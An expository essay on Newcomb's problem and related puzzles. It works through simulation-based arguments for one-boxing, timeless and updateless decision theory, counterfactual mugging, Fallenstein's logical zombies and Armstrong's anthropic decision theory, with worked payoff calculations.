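Neal says he would find the case for two-boxing convincing if philosophers hadn't overlooked how the predictor manages to be so accurate. He thinks the predictor must scan your brain and simulate your thinking, because any part of your memory can affect what you do and this choice must be hard to predict for at least some people. Nozick had excluded backward causation, and Neal says anyone who believes in some other method should at least hint at what it is.

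Neal then states a premise that Aaronson leaves out, a functionalist view of consciousness. If you accept it, the simulation will create another conscious being, and you can't know that you aren't that being. Neal supposes that the simulated you has sympathy for the real you, or that you had meant to give the money to charity all along. One-boxing may then bring the real you $1,000,000, and at worst it costs $1,000.

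Neal also answers the informed friend argument, in which a friend who can see into the boxes would always advise you to take both. He replies that if you are the simulation, your friend may not be there, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise you to one-box. The second part of this reply works only if your friend is as unsure as you are about being in a simulation, because a friend who knew you were both real would be right to recommend both boxes.

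Neither the simulation nor the predictor has to be perfect. Neal imagines a highly accurate simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. The assistant's mistakes have nothing to do with what sort of person you are, so you have no reason to think that you in particular could beat the game. But if the simulation went wrong whenever a contestant thought of one particular argument, and you had just thought of it, you would have reason to expect a mistake and would no longer be facing a proper Newcomb problem.

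Neal had written a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. He says two other people reached the idea independently, Aaronson and a blogger called Count Iblis, who wrote about it in December 2005. Stuart (2020), in *Outside the Box*, adds the physicist David Deutsch.

Neal and Aaronson both argue that you should one-box because you may be the simulation, but they define a copy of you differently. Aaronson defines it by its ability to predict you, while Neal requires a conscious being whose situation you can't distinguish from your own. A functionally exact but non-conscious duplicate of you meets Aaronson's definition but not Neal's. If we take Aaronson's definition literally, the same is true of a predictor who proves what your decision procedure will return without having to run the procedure.

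Aaronson's definition covers more cases, but it doesn't establish his conclusion that you can't tell which of the two you are. That depends on your evidence. A zombie would report the pinch exactly as you do, but if you can feel it, applying the word "you" to the zombie as well doesn't make you unsure that you feel it. To show that you can't tell, Aaronson needs either functionalism about experience or the view that your own experience isn't evidence about which of them you are. Neal openly assumes functionalism, so we can see when his argument would fail.

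### What causal decision theory recommends

Let s be your credence that you are the simulation. Suppose, as Neal does, that you want the original to do well whichever one you are. CDT holds constant everything your act doesn't influence, including what the other one does.

- If you are the original, one-boxing costs $1,000, whatever the opaque box contains.
- If you are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The original will collect it whether she takes one box or two.

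One-boxing is therefore better by

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is the worse act if you are the simulation. If you divide your credence equally, as Elga's Indifference principle requires, your credence s that you are the simulation is 1/2, and one-boxing is better by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. Neal reaches the same figure in his 2026 paper. The two acts are equally good when s × 1,000,000 = (1 − s) × 1,000, which gives s = 1/1001. CDT recommends one-boxing if s is greater than this.

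So the argument doesn't really depend on Indifference. You could reject even odds and still one-box, as long as you thought there was at least a 0.1% chance that you were the simulation. If you started from even odds, you should switch to two-boxing only if you came across a clue that the original was more than 1,000 times as likely to come across as the simulation was.

Neal's careless assistant fits in easily. Suppose the simulation always matches the original, but the assistant's mistakes reduce the predictor's accuracy to R. If you are the simulation, one-boxing now raises the chance of a full box from 1 − R to R, instead of from 0 to 1. With s at 1/2, one-boxing is better whenever

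(2R − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

The predictor's reliability, R, has to exceed 0.5005, as EDT also requires. The two theories give the same threshold provided that the errors come from the assistant and not from a bad simulation.

### How confident you must be that the simulation is conscious

You don't have to be a convinced functionalist to be moved by this argument. Neither Aaronson nor Neal worked out in 2005 or 2006 how confident you would need to be that the simulation is conscious, but you can find the answer with simple arithmetic. Let c be your credence that the simulation is conscious. Assume that you are certain you are conscious, and that you could only be a conscious being. You could then be either the original or the simulation if the simulation is conscious, but only the original if it isn't.

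A thirder gives double weight to the world with two candidates, so the weights add up to 2c + (1 − c) = 1 + c, and her credence that she is the simulation is c ÷ (1 + c). A halfer splits c equally between the two candidates, so her credence is c ÷ 2.

One-boxing wins only if these credences exceed 1/1001. The table shows what c has to be in this game and in one whose prizes are much closer in size.

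| Opaque and transparent prizes | Credence in being the simulation must exceed | For a thirder, c must exceed | For a halfer, c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 and $1,000 | 1/1001 | 1/1000 | 2/1001 |
| $2,000 and $1,000 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

With the usual prizes, even a firm sceptic about machine consciousness should one-box. If you are 90% sure that the simulation has no experience, c is 0.1, and one-boxing is better by $90,000 if you are a thirder and by $49,050 if you are a halfer. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better only if you are more than about 99.8% sure as a halfer, or 99.9% sure as a thirder.

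This result depends heavily on the large prize being $1,000,000. With prizes of $2,000 and $1,000, the same sceptic should take both boxes under either rule. For some other values of c, the choice of rule now changes the decision. If c is 0.6, one-boxing is better by $125 for a thirder and worse by $100 for a halfer. The dispute about Sleeping Beauty hardly affects the usual version of Newcomb's problem, but in this version two causal decision theorists could agree about the predictor, the prizes and the philosophy of mind and still choose differently.

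Under both rules, CDT's advice matches the ex ante optimal policy when c is 1. If the predictor is perfect, one-boxers get the opaque prize and two-boxers get the transparent one, so one-boxing is the better policy whenever the opaque prize is larger. When you are certain that the simulation is conscious, s is 1/2 and CDT recommends one-boxing under the same condition. As c falls, CDT stops recommending one-boxing, first in games where the prizes are close and then in games where they are further apart, although one-boxers would still end up richer in all of them.

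When c is 0, your credence in being the simulation is also 0 under either rule, so CDT recommends two-boxing again. Your c might be 0 because you are certain that no computer has experiences, or because you know that the predictor used a coarse model. Stuart reports a more exotic way for c to be 0, which Patrick Hayden and his student Noah Shutty have investigated at Stanford. It uses counterfactual quantum computation, a method of inferring the result of a computation without performing it. Hayden argues that a predictor could use this method to learn what a simulation of you would choose without creating a conscious copy, and that this reinstates the paradox.

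Hayden's predictor could be right every time, just like one who ran a conscious simulation for each prediction, and her contestants would win the same amounts. Anyone who thinks you should still one-box against her needs a reason other than that you might be the simulation. One reason, suggested by Aaronson's reply to Erickson, is that your choice settles what your decision procedure returns, wherever the predictor gets that output and whether or not anything there has experiences.

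## Choice as the output of a computation, 2006 to 2014

When Jeff Erickson joked that his simulation would take one box so that he could take two, Aaronson answered that Erickson and his simulation can't choose differently. If so, you have reason to one-box even when you know you are the original. Several writers between 2006 and 2014 built a theory of choice on this idea. They held that your decision settles what a certain computation returns, and that the computation returns the same thing wherever it runs.

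### Acting for the sake of what is already so

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) defends one-boxing as part of a larger attempt to fit choice into a mechanical universe. He starts from the same place in a 2009 talk, arguing that machines such as ourselves make choices in a reasonable sense of the word even if the universe is deterministic, and that we need no free will exempt from physics to do so.

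Drescher thinks you can act for the sake of something without causing it. He says a choice can also have a "subjunctive means-end relation" to a state of affairs, which means that the state of affairs would obtain if you chose one way and not if you chose the other. One-boxing has this relation to the box being full. A reviewer of *Good and Real* notes the strange consequence that you can rationally act for the sake of something you know is already the case, and admits that a first reading didn't make this intuitive. Another early reader complains that the relation behaves much like causation, and that if it isn't causation it looks like mere correlation. The worry is reasonable, because acting for the sake of something already settled can be foolish, as it is for Nozick's man, who avoids scholarship in the hope that he hasn't inherited a deadly gene.

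The Prisoner's Dilemma, which Drescher discusses too, makes the relation easier to see. Two players each cooperate or defect without communicating. In the version used by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players are identical deterministic agents and know it. A causal decision theorist assigns some probability p to the other player's cooperating and holds it constant:

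- Cooperating is worth 2p.
- Defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

So CDT recommends defecting. But identical agents in identical situations can't act differently, so neither can get the 3. They will both get 2 or both get 1. Drescher holds that you can't cause the other player to cooperate, but your cooperating can entail that the other does.

Soares and Fallenstein describe the two actions as logically connected but causally separate. They accept that reprogramming one of the agents after the copying can break the connection, and say that if you could do this, you should make that agent defect, because the other would no longer have to match it.

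### Two calculators

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains how a logical connection differs from an ordinary correlation. He imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to compute 678 × 987 at the same moment, too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected every transistor in both but haven't done the multiplication. A reliable source says the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

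You might then pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, and another $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669,168. But you wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen. You know that the calculators will agree, so you put the chance of both at practically zero, rather than the 25% it would be if the displays were like two separate coin tosses.

With an ordinary correlation, full knowledge of the physical starting conditions would make the two outcomes independent. For example, if you know exactly how two dice are loaded and thrown, seeing one result doesn't help you predict the other. Here you already know the complete physical state of both calculators, but seeing one display would still let you infer the other, because you haven't done the arithmetic. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable to his diagram for the output of the abstract computation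 and connects it to both displays. The variable represents the uncertainty of someone who can't work out every consequence of what she knows. He isn't claiming that abstract computations exist in some other realm and act on matter.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) also treats your decision as the output of a computation that may run in more than one place. Under TDT, you should choose the output that would lead to the best result if the computation returned it everywhere it runs.

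Yudkowsky applies this to Andy, a person whose mind runs on a medium that can be copied exactly. At 7 a.m., the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings. She runs the copy and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, depending on what the copy chooses. At 8 a.m., after hearing a truthful recording that the predictor has already acted, Andy makes his own choice. Yudkowsky sets aside the debate over whether such a copy would be "really you" or "just a copy", which he calls "wholly orthogonal" to his essay. His argument requires only that one computation can have two physical instances.

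### Newcomb's problem with one output

Suppose Andy and the simulation carry out the same computation on the same inputs. There are two cases to compare:

- If the output is "one-box", the simulation one-boxes, the predictor fills the opaque box, and Andy takes it. He gets $1,000,000.
- If the output is "two-box", the simulation two-boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and Andy takes both. He gets $1,000.

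One-boxing is better by $999,000. This calculation uses only the prizes, the predictor's rule for filling the box and the assumption that the same computation runs in both places. It doesn't use Andy's credence that he is the simulation or his credence that the simulation is conscious, so it would stay the same if we replaced the simulation with a zombie and told Andy we had done so.

Andy may not be sure that the predictor's process shares his computation. Yudkowsky allows for this by adding a variable for which computation she used. Let k be Andy's credence that her process returns whatever his does. If it doesn't, assume that the contents of the box are independent of his output, and let m be the probability that the box is full in that case.

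- One-boxing: k × $1,000,000 + (1 − k) × m × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − k) × m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better by k × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so Andy should one-box if k is greater than 1/1000. This is almost the same as the threshold of 1/1001 for the credence that you are the simulation. You could estimate k from the predictor's methods and record, but to estimate the chance that you are the simulation, you would also need a view about which things have experiences.

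The table compares the two arguments by showing how much better one-boxing is than two-boxing if you know which method the predictor used. The middle column gives the results for CDT with halfing.

| How the predictor works out your choice | If you might be the simulation | If you set a shared output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation, certainly conscious | +$499,500 | +$999,000 |
| Exact simulation, 10% likely to be conscious | +$49,050 | +$999,000 |
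| Exact simulation, certainly not conscious | −$1,000 | +$999,000 |
| Proof of your output, with no simulation | −$1,000 | +$999,000 |
| Rule that ignores your reasoning | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

The figures differ even in the top row because the two arguments give your choice different effects. If you might be the simulation, your choice affects either the prediction or the real boxes, depending on whether you are the simulation or the original, and you treat the other's act as fixed. Because the two acts are separate, Erickson's plan for the simulation to take one box and the original to take two looks attractive. If your choice instead sets an output that both share, the plan is impossible because no single output makes them act differently.

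On this view, a simulation that runs the same computation as the agent on the same inputs is not an additional decision-maker. There is one decision, and it takes effect in two places. This holds whether the simulation has no experiences or experiences as rich as the agent's.

### When the original can tell which one it is

Yudkowsky illustrates the condition about inputs with a case in which the real Andy chooses in a room with green walls and the predictor simulates him in rooms of every other colour. The simulations will still predict his choice well if Andy doesn't know which colour marks the real room. The Andy in the red room may think that red is somehow important, but he'll probably make the same choice as the Andy in the blue room. If Andy knew that only the real room was green, he could two-box there and one-box in every other room.

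Your own experience can't do the job of the green walls if the simulation is functionally exact, because it gives your decision procedure no input that the simulation's lacks. If you reason that you are feeling something, that the simulation feels nothing, and that you must therefore be in the real room and can safely take both boxes, the simulation will reach the same conclusion. It has a counterpart to whatever leads you to say that you are feeling something. It therefore takes both boxes too, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. You end up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, even though you were right that you were in the real room.

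The predictor may also compute Andy's output by a shorter method. Yudkowsky mentions the schoolboy Gauss, who found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the predictor's shortcut provably returns the same answer as Andy's computation, Yudkowsky represents both with a single variable. If the shortcut is merely reliable, he makes her prediction depend on Andy's computation with some probability of error, a solution he concedes is "somewhat ad-hoc". Each act then has the same expected value as it does in EDT.

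### Gum and genes

TDT gives the same figures as EDT here, but it also has an answer to Nozick, who had asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from the cases in which a gene lies behind both a choice and a misfortune. Yudkowsky uses a case about chewing gum. A certain gene inclines people to chew gum and also gives them deadly throat abscesses. Chewing gum actually offers some protection:

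| | Deaths among those who chew | Deaths among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Without the gene | 8% | 11% |

Learning that you chew gum would be bad news, since it suggests that you have the gene. Under a simple application of EDT, you should therefore abstain, although some evidential decision theorists argue that their theory avoids this result. Under TDT, you should chew. If your computation returned "chew", you would be no more likely to have the gene, and you would be less likely to die whether or not you had it. The predictor's box is different because she chose its contents based on how you reason, so if your reasoning had led to a different choice, she would have predicted that choice instead.

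Two-boxers can object to varying the output at all. If your decision procedure is deterministic, it has only one output on a given input, and supposing that it returned something else is like supposing that 678 × 987 equalled a different number. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says that everyone who deliberates has to imagine such impossibilities. Before you decide, you don't know which imagined outcome is impossible. A causal decision theorist who varies her own act and holds the simulation's act constant is imagining one computation with two different answers, which she can see is impossible.

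He also offers a reply on behalf of the causal decision theorist. She can say that the right way to test what would happen if she took one box is to have an outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the one-box button for her, in which case she would get nothing. No observation can decide between these ways of imagining the alternative, because they disagree only about the choice that nobody makes. Soares and Fallenstein agree with Yudkowsky about what to choose, but they admit that there is not yet a satisfactory theory of such suppositions. The $999,000 figure therefore depends on the claim that you may vary the output in both places at once. A committed two-boxer will reject that claim, and she can do so without appealing to consciousness.

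### Choosing without updating

Dai (2009) had proposed a more radical version of the idea the year before. *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output, Y. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with that input will receive Y. The choice also affects any program that uses a different subroutine whose output always matches that of S.

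Dai then treats the physical world as a program that contains S, possibly in many places. S searches for all the places where the world calls it with input X, estimates how the world would unfold for each possible output, and returns the output that leads to the best result. It does not need to determine which of these places it is in. This also removes the absentminded driver's conflict. He returns the same rule at both intersections, so he does the same calculation on the road as he did in the bar and again decides to exit with probability 1/3.

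This approach became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because Dai's algorithm doesn't revise the probabilities of possible worlds when it receives an input. An ordinary reasoner would rule out the worlds that the input contradicts and raise the probability of the rest. Dai's algorithm can still usually ignore worlds in which it would never receive the input, because its output for that input makes no difference there.

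An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the agent has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. The agent wants to maximise its average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. To do this, it should always answer with the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is the same answer ordinary updating would give. If the first ball is red, for instance, its next answer should be 4/9.

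McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a version that chooses a rule for all inputs together. The agent considers every function f that assigns an output to each possible input, and calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best function (in effect, the ex ante optimal policy) before looking at its input, then takes the action that function assigns to the input.

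In Newcomb's problem, TDT and UDT both recommend one-boxing. They give different recommendations in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $100. If it lands tails, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and she is asking for the money.

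In Dai's version you start with $100. Assuming that the predictor is perfect, the two policies compare as follows:

- Paying: 1/2 × $0 + 1/2 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refusing: 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $100 = $100

UDT therefore recommends paying, even though you already know the coin landed heads. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, but LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that someone who followed either theory would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. TDT also recommends refusing, because it picks the best output given what you know now. You would have received the money only if the coin had landed tails, and you know it didn't.

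### Logical zombies

In Newcomb's problem, a person who chooses the output of a computation she shares with the simulation can be certain that she is the original and still one-box, because she learns nothing about what is in the box from being the original. In counterfactual mugging, she does learn which way the coin fell, and if she acts on that evidence she loses the larger prize. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, asked whether being conscious might be evidence of this kind.

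Fallenstein defines a logical zombie, or l-zombie, as a program that would compute a particular human being's thoughts and surroundings if anyone ran it, but that nobody ever runs. If someone ran it, the simulated person would say "I think, therefore I am", but because nobody does, the program isn't conscious. A program that was somehow conscious without running would not count as an l-zombie. Unlike an ordinary zombie, which behaves physically like a conscious person but has no experience, an l-zombie has no physical behavior at all.

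Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies, because the universe may well be infinite, in which case every physically possible brain probably exists somewhere. But this isn't completely certain, so Fallenstein also considers a small world in which only a few of the mathematically possible people actually exist. The question is how you should reason there, given that an l-zombie would also claim to be conscious and to exist.

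If you weren't allowed to treat your experience as evidence, you would have to conclude that you were almost certainly an l-zombie, since l-zombies would vastly outnumber real people. You couldn't avoid this conclusion by arguing that your universe seems to follow simple laws and is therefore a good candidate for being real. In some of the possible programs, you falsely remember having evidence for simple laws. Even if the simple laws are real, your only reason to think that they ever produced you is that you exist, which you weren't allowed to assume.

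Fallenstein finds this conclusion unacceptable and proposes that you update on your experience after all. The l-zombies follow the same policy and wrongly conclude that they exist, but every "I think, therefore I am" that anyone actually experiences is true, so the policy seems to do no harm. In the earlier variant of Elga's coma case, a zombie woke up and announced the wrong result, whereas the l-zombies announce nothing. Fallenstein endorses the policy only provisionally, and remains uneasy that a mathematical process explains everything you say about being conscious while actually being conscious takes something more.

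The mistakes would also be harmless in practice if l-zombies never affected anything. But a predictor can make the real world depend on what one of them would do. In Fallenstein's version of counterfactual mugging, the coin has only a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. The predictor tells you that it did land heads and offers you two options:

- A: she creates an AI that secures a good future for humanity.
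- B: she destroys humanity.

Before the toss, she predicted which of these you would choose after heads. If the coin had landed tails, she would have created the AI if she had predicted B, and destroyed humanity if she had predicted A.

| Your choice after heads | Heads (probability 0.001) | Tails (probability 0.999) | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Humanity survives | She destroys humanity | 0.001 |
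| B | She destroys humanity | Humanity survives | 0.999 |

If you had thought about this in advance, you would have wanted to be someone who chooses B. But now you are consciously hearing the predictor say that the coin landed heads. If she made her prediction without running you, nobody would have this experience after tails, so you can infer that the coin landed heads and that A will save humanity and B will destroy it. Someone who updates on being conscious therefore chooses A.

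Fallenstein chooses B. If the coin lands tails, the version of you that hears "heads" is an l-zombie, and the predictor acts on what that l-zombie would do. The l-zombie reasons as you do, so if you infer from your experience that the coin landed heads and choose A, it wrongly makes the same inference and also chooses A, and humanity is lost. Fallenstein had defended updating on the grounds that the l-zombies' mistakes do no harm, but in this case they do great harm. The computation that makes the choice is the same mathematical object however the coin lands, so it has no evidence about the coin.

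Fallenstein concludes that you should choose B and be deeply sad about it, even though that policy saves humanity 999 times out of 1,000. A real person feels cheerful about choosing B only if the coin landed heads, and humanity is then about to be destroyed. If the coin landed tails, nobody feels the cheerfulness, because it is only part of a computation that never runs.

Fallenstein therefore applies one rule to beliefs and feelings and another to actions. Fallenstein grants that beliefs updated on being conscious play no fundamental part in deciding what to do, but still wants them as a picture of the physical world. The same distinction underlies a disagreement with Dai about whatever stops civilisations from lasting. If you had to choose between the world being destroyed now and a million years ago, you should choose now, so that humanity at least gets the time it has had. Dai had inferred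 from this that learning the great danger lies ahead of us rather than behind us would be good news. Fallenstein accepts the choice but sees no reason to welcome the news.

### Whether a procedure that nobody runs has an output

Some of Fallenstein's readers thought the set-up was incoherent. One of them said that an l-zombie would have to run to do anything, and then it would no longer be an l-zombie. Fallenstein replied that the predictor could predict your choice without running you, since she might infer it from what you had written on similar questions. A conscious person had written those things, but that person had only thought about the predictor's offer and had never received it.

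A critic then asked how working out what a program would do differs from running it. Suppose Bob says his computer has no JavaScript interpreter, only software that examines JavaScript programs, works out what they would output if run, and displays the result. Bob is talking nonsense, because that is what an interpreter does. Similarly, if you could carry on one side of a conversation by working out at every turn what a certain mind would say, it's hard to see how you could have avoided running that mind.

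Other readers gave examples of learning a program's output without going through its steps. If you have seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you can guess that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000. You may also be able to prove that a program will never stop, which you couldn't establish by running it. These examples show that you can sometimes predict what a program will do without running it, but the programs are much simpler than a person. Bob's software shows that predicting a program does amount to running it, at least if the prediction reproduces each step. Nobody in the exchange established how much of a person's decision process a predictor would have to run.

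Readers also disputed whether a decision procedure that never runs has any output to predict. Scott Garrabrant compared a decision procedure to pi, which has a googolth digit although nobody has calculated it. In his view, a procedure has an output in the same sense whether or not it runs. His opponents answered that a calculator nobody switches on will never display the sum of 6 and 9. One of them argued that Fallenstein had mixed up two suppositions by imagining the program running to get the statement "I am conscious", and then imagining it not running to call the statement false. On this argument, no program ever falsely says it is conscious, because any program that actually makes the statement is running.

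Both sides are partly right, because "output" can mean either what a procedure would return or what it has returned. A procedure that has never run has returned nothing, so it's misleading to describe l-zombies as drawing false conclusions. But the predictor acts on what your procedure would return, whether or not it has run, and UDT also has you choose what it would return. As another reader remarked, this is the more useful notion for analysing decisions, whatever we call it. Fallenstein's case for B therefore requires only that your procedure would return the same answer whichever way the coin fell, not that l-zombies think.

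Suppose, though, that the critics are right and that before tossing the coin, the predictor has to run a conscious copy of you and tell it that the coin landed heads. Then hearing "heads" is poor evidence of heads, because the copy hears it too, and the coin usually lands tails afterwards. A halfer's credence that they are the copy and the coin will land tails would be 0.999, and a thirder's would be about 0.998. CDT would now also recommend B to anyone who wants humanity to survive, for the same reason it recommends one-boxing in Neal's argument. So you should choose B whether or not predicting you means running you, but if it doesn't, the shared output is your only reason.

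### The green sky

In 2010 Fallenstein had held the narrower view that the only reason to pay in counterfactual mugging was that you would earlier have wanted to turn yourself into someone who pays. Moving the coin toss into the distant past removes this reason. Suppose the predictor says that the toss happened a million years ago, and that the opposite result would have led her to make the sky green. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever been in a position to gain by becoming someone who pays. Fallenstein concluded that you should refuse.

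Fallenstein retracts this in the second of the 2014 posts. If the sky had turned green, you and everyone you know would be l-zombies, but the predictor could still have worked out what you would do and acted on it. Possible people who grew up under a green sky reason as you do, and you cannot arrange for only the real ones to update on their experience, so you should pay even under a blue sky.

The same post gives another reason not to update, using a case in which your choice affects whether you are ever conscious of having to make it. The predictor put you to sleep in 2014 and wakes you in 2100. She hands you a button that will seriously harm you if you press it, and explains that either humanity has flourished and she predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has wiped itself out and she predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise, she would have woken you without giving you a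 button.

Say that the two fates of humanity were equally likely, that the predictor is right 99% of the time, that humanity's survival is worth 1,000 and that the harm to you is worth −1. (The figures are illustrative, but the structure is Fallenstein's.) If you update on having the button, the calculation goes like this:

- If you press it, the probability that humanity has flourished is 0.99, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989.
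- If you don't, the probability is 0.01, so not pressing is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

Your choice affects whether you get the button and whether it harms you, but not what happened to humanity, so it is absurd that it looks as if you should press the button to save humanity. Under the original probabilities, humanity's survival contributes 500 either way. People who would press the button have a 1/2 chance of being handed it and harmed, so pressing is worth 499.5 and not pressing is worth 500.

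Fallenstein considers whether updating might mean not caring about the worlds in which you aren't conscious of making the choice, rather than ruling them out. This doesn't help, because you would still press the button. If you count only the worlds in which you consciously hold it, pressing is worth 1/2 × 989 and not pressing is worth 1/2 × 10.

As a compromise, one reader suggested caring somewhat less about such worlds without ignoring them. Suppose the predictor in the fair-coin mugging asks for $100 and offers only $101. UDT recommends paying, for an average gain of 50 cents. But if a dollar in the other world matters to you less than 100/101 as much as a dollar in this one, you should refuse. The reader allowed that the weight might depend on whose interests were at stake, so that your concern for others would stay constant while your concern for yourself would change as you learned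 which world you were in.

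## Whose payoff the simulation is choosing for

Whether you care only about yourself or also about others matters in Newcomb's problem too. Only the original gets any money, so the possibility that you are the simulation gives you a reason to one-box only if you care how much the original gets.

### The premise about the original's earnings

Aaronson states the missing premise in a comment under his 2005 post. Replying to the reader who thought a simulator could wait for your choice before settling what is in the box, he says that even in a simulated world your goal "(by assumption)" is to maximise the expected earnings of the "you" in the real world. He doesn't defend the assumption. Further down, he explains that a dollar in such puzzles stands for one unit of whatever you value, but that doesn't explain why a simulation should value a unit that somebody else receives.

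*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student who had reached the argument independently, is more cautious. The student assumes that an agent who knew it was a simulation would try to do as well as possible for its real-world counterpart, but isn't sure this is reasonable and calls it a possible "failure point". The post's only defence of the assumption is that someone designing a utility-maximising agent would probably want it to behave this way.

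Cooper and colleagues build the premise into their mathematics. Several parts of the world may act in their framework, but the only utility function is the agent's, and it assigns a value to each way the whole episode can end. They therefore judge a simulation's act by its results for the agent, and their model does not include a simulation that wants something for itself.

### What a selfish chooser would do

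Suppose you think it equally likely that you are the original and that you are the simulation. CDT tells you to hold the other one's act constant. What you should do then depends on what you would want if you turned out to be the simulation:

- You want the original to have the money. This is the case that Aaronson and Neal describe, and one-boxing is better by $499,500.
- You care only about yourself, and the simulation gains nothing either way. One-boxing still costs you $1,000 if you are the original, but it no longer does you any good if you are the simulation. Two-boxing is better by 1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × $0 = $500.
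- You care only about yourself, and the simulation can enjoy a simulated $1,000 from the transparent box. Two-boxing now gets you an extra $1,000 whichever one you are, so it is better by $1,000 and dominates one-boxing again.

Neal considers the second case and agrees that CDT then recommends two-boxing, though he gives no figure. None of these authors states the $500 and $1,000 figures, which follow from the prizes by simple arithmetic. The third case assumes a generous predictor. The student imagines that the simulation would find the boxes "full of static or something" and then cease to exist.

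You may also care about the original a little. Let a be the value to you, if you are the simulation, of a dollar that goes to the original, compared with a dollar for yourself. If the simulation gains nothing, one-boxing is better by

1/2 × a × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000

This is positive whenever a is greater than 1/1000, so you only have to value the original's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent. If the simulation can enjoy the simulated $1,000, the threshold rises to a fifth of a cent. With the usual prizes, the premise is therefore much weaker than Aaronson's wording suggests. But if the prizes were $2,000 and $1,000, you would have to value the original's dollar at more than fifty cents.

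Doubts about sympathy and doubts about consciousness compound each other. A halfer who is 90% sure that the simulation has no experience has only a 5% credence in being the simulation, so *a* has to exceed (0.95 × 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000,000), or 1.9 cents on the dollar, for CDT to recommend one-boxing. For a thirder with the same doubts, the threshold is one cent. Even with these doubts, you would have to be very selfish for CDT to recommend two-boxing.

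The student applies the same premise to a counterfactual mugging in which you may lose $100 for the sake of a possible $1,000,000. Suppose the predictor simulates you only if the coin falls the way that could win you the million. When the predictor asks for the $100, you are either the original, who will lose it by paying, or a simulation whose answer decides whether the original gets the million. If you give these two possibilities equal credence and care fully about the original, paying is better by $500,000 − $50 = $499,950. CDT then recommends paying, although it recommends refusing if you are sure you are the original. If you cared only about yourself and a simulated loss meant nothing to you, paying would be worse by $50.

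Neal thinks it would be "bizarre" for a simulation not to sympathise with the original, because its thoughts are nearly identical to the original's and it is never sure that it isn't the original. One of his conditions for a proper Newcomb problem excludes any motive to affect what another participant receives, so for his view to be consistent, the original can't count as another participant in that sense. He also sets aside the worry that there is no original and nobody will ever pay anyone, which he admits would be a major concern in reality.

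In a footnote, Neal doubts that a simulation's indifference to the original is coherent. It would require a special concern for "me" that didn't extend to people who resemble me, however closely. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so he thinks the same attitude would leave me unconcerned about my own future. Since decisions affect only the future, an egoist of this kind would have no reason to prefer one option over another.

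An egoist can reasonably answer that she cares about her future self because it will develop out of her present self. The original doesn't develop out of the simulation. Both come from the person the predictor scanned, and the simulation stops developing when the predictor switches it off. But what counts as selfish depends on what makes somebody you. If what matters is having the right kind of psychology, whatever it came from, then Neal's position is stronger, because the original will soon be thinking almost exactly what the simulation is thinking now.

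### Identical copies with different preferences

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes this dependence on preferences the basis of a decision theory. He asks which bets Sleeping Beauty should accept, and argues that the answer depends on how she values her other wakings or copies. He doesn't try to settle whether she should be a halfer or a thirder.

Copies can be identical and still want different things. In the revised report, Armstrong (2017) compares them to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but would be on opposite sides of a war. Two selfish copies likewise both think "everything to me!", but each wants the gains to go to a different person. If the copies care about a common cause, their preferences still agree when every pronoun is replaced with a name.

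Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She will get the offer once after heads and twice after tails. Since she can't tell her wakings apart, she will give the same answer each time. What is the highest price, x, that she should pay?

If she cares only about some cause and will give it all her winnings, she should add up the results of both purchases after tails:

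1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive for any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average well-being of her copies, and treats Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's as different people, the second purchase after tails doesn't raise the average:

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x

She should now pay at most £1/2. The first Beauty bets as you would expect a thirder to, and the second as you would expect a halfer to, but neither has had to assign a probability to being in any particular waking.

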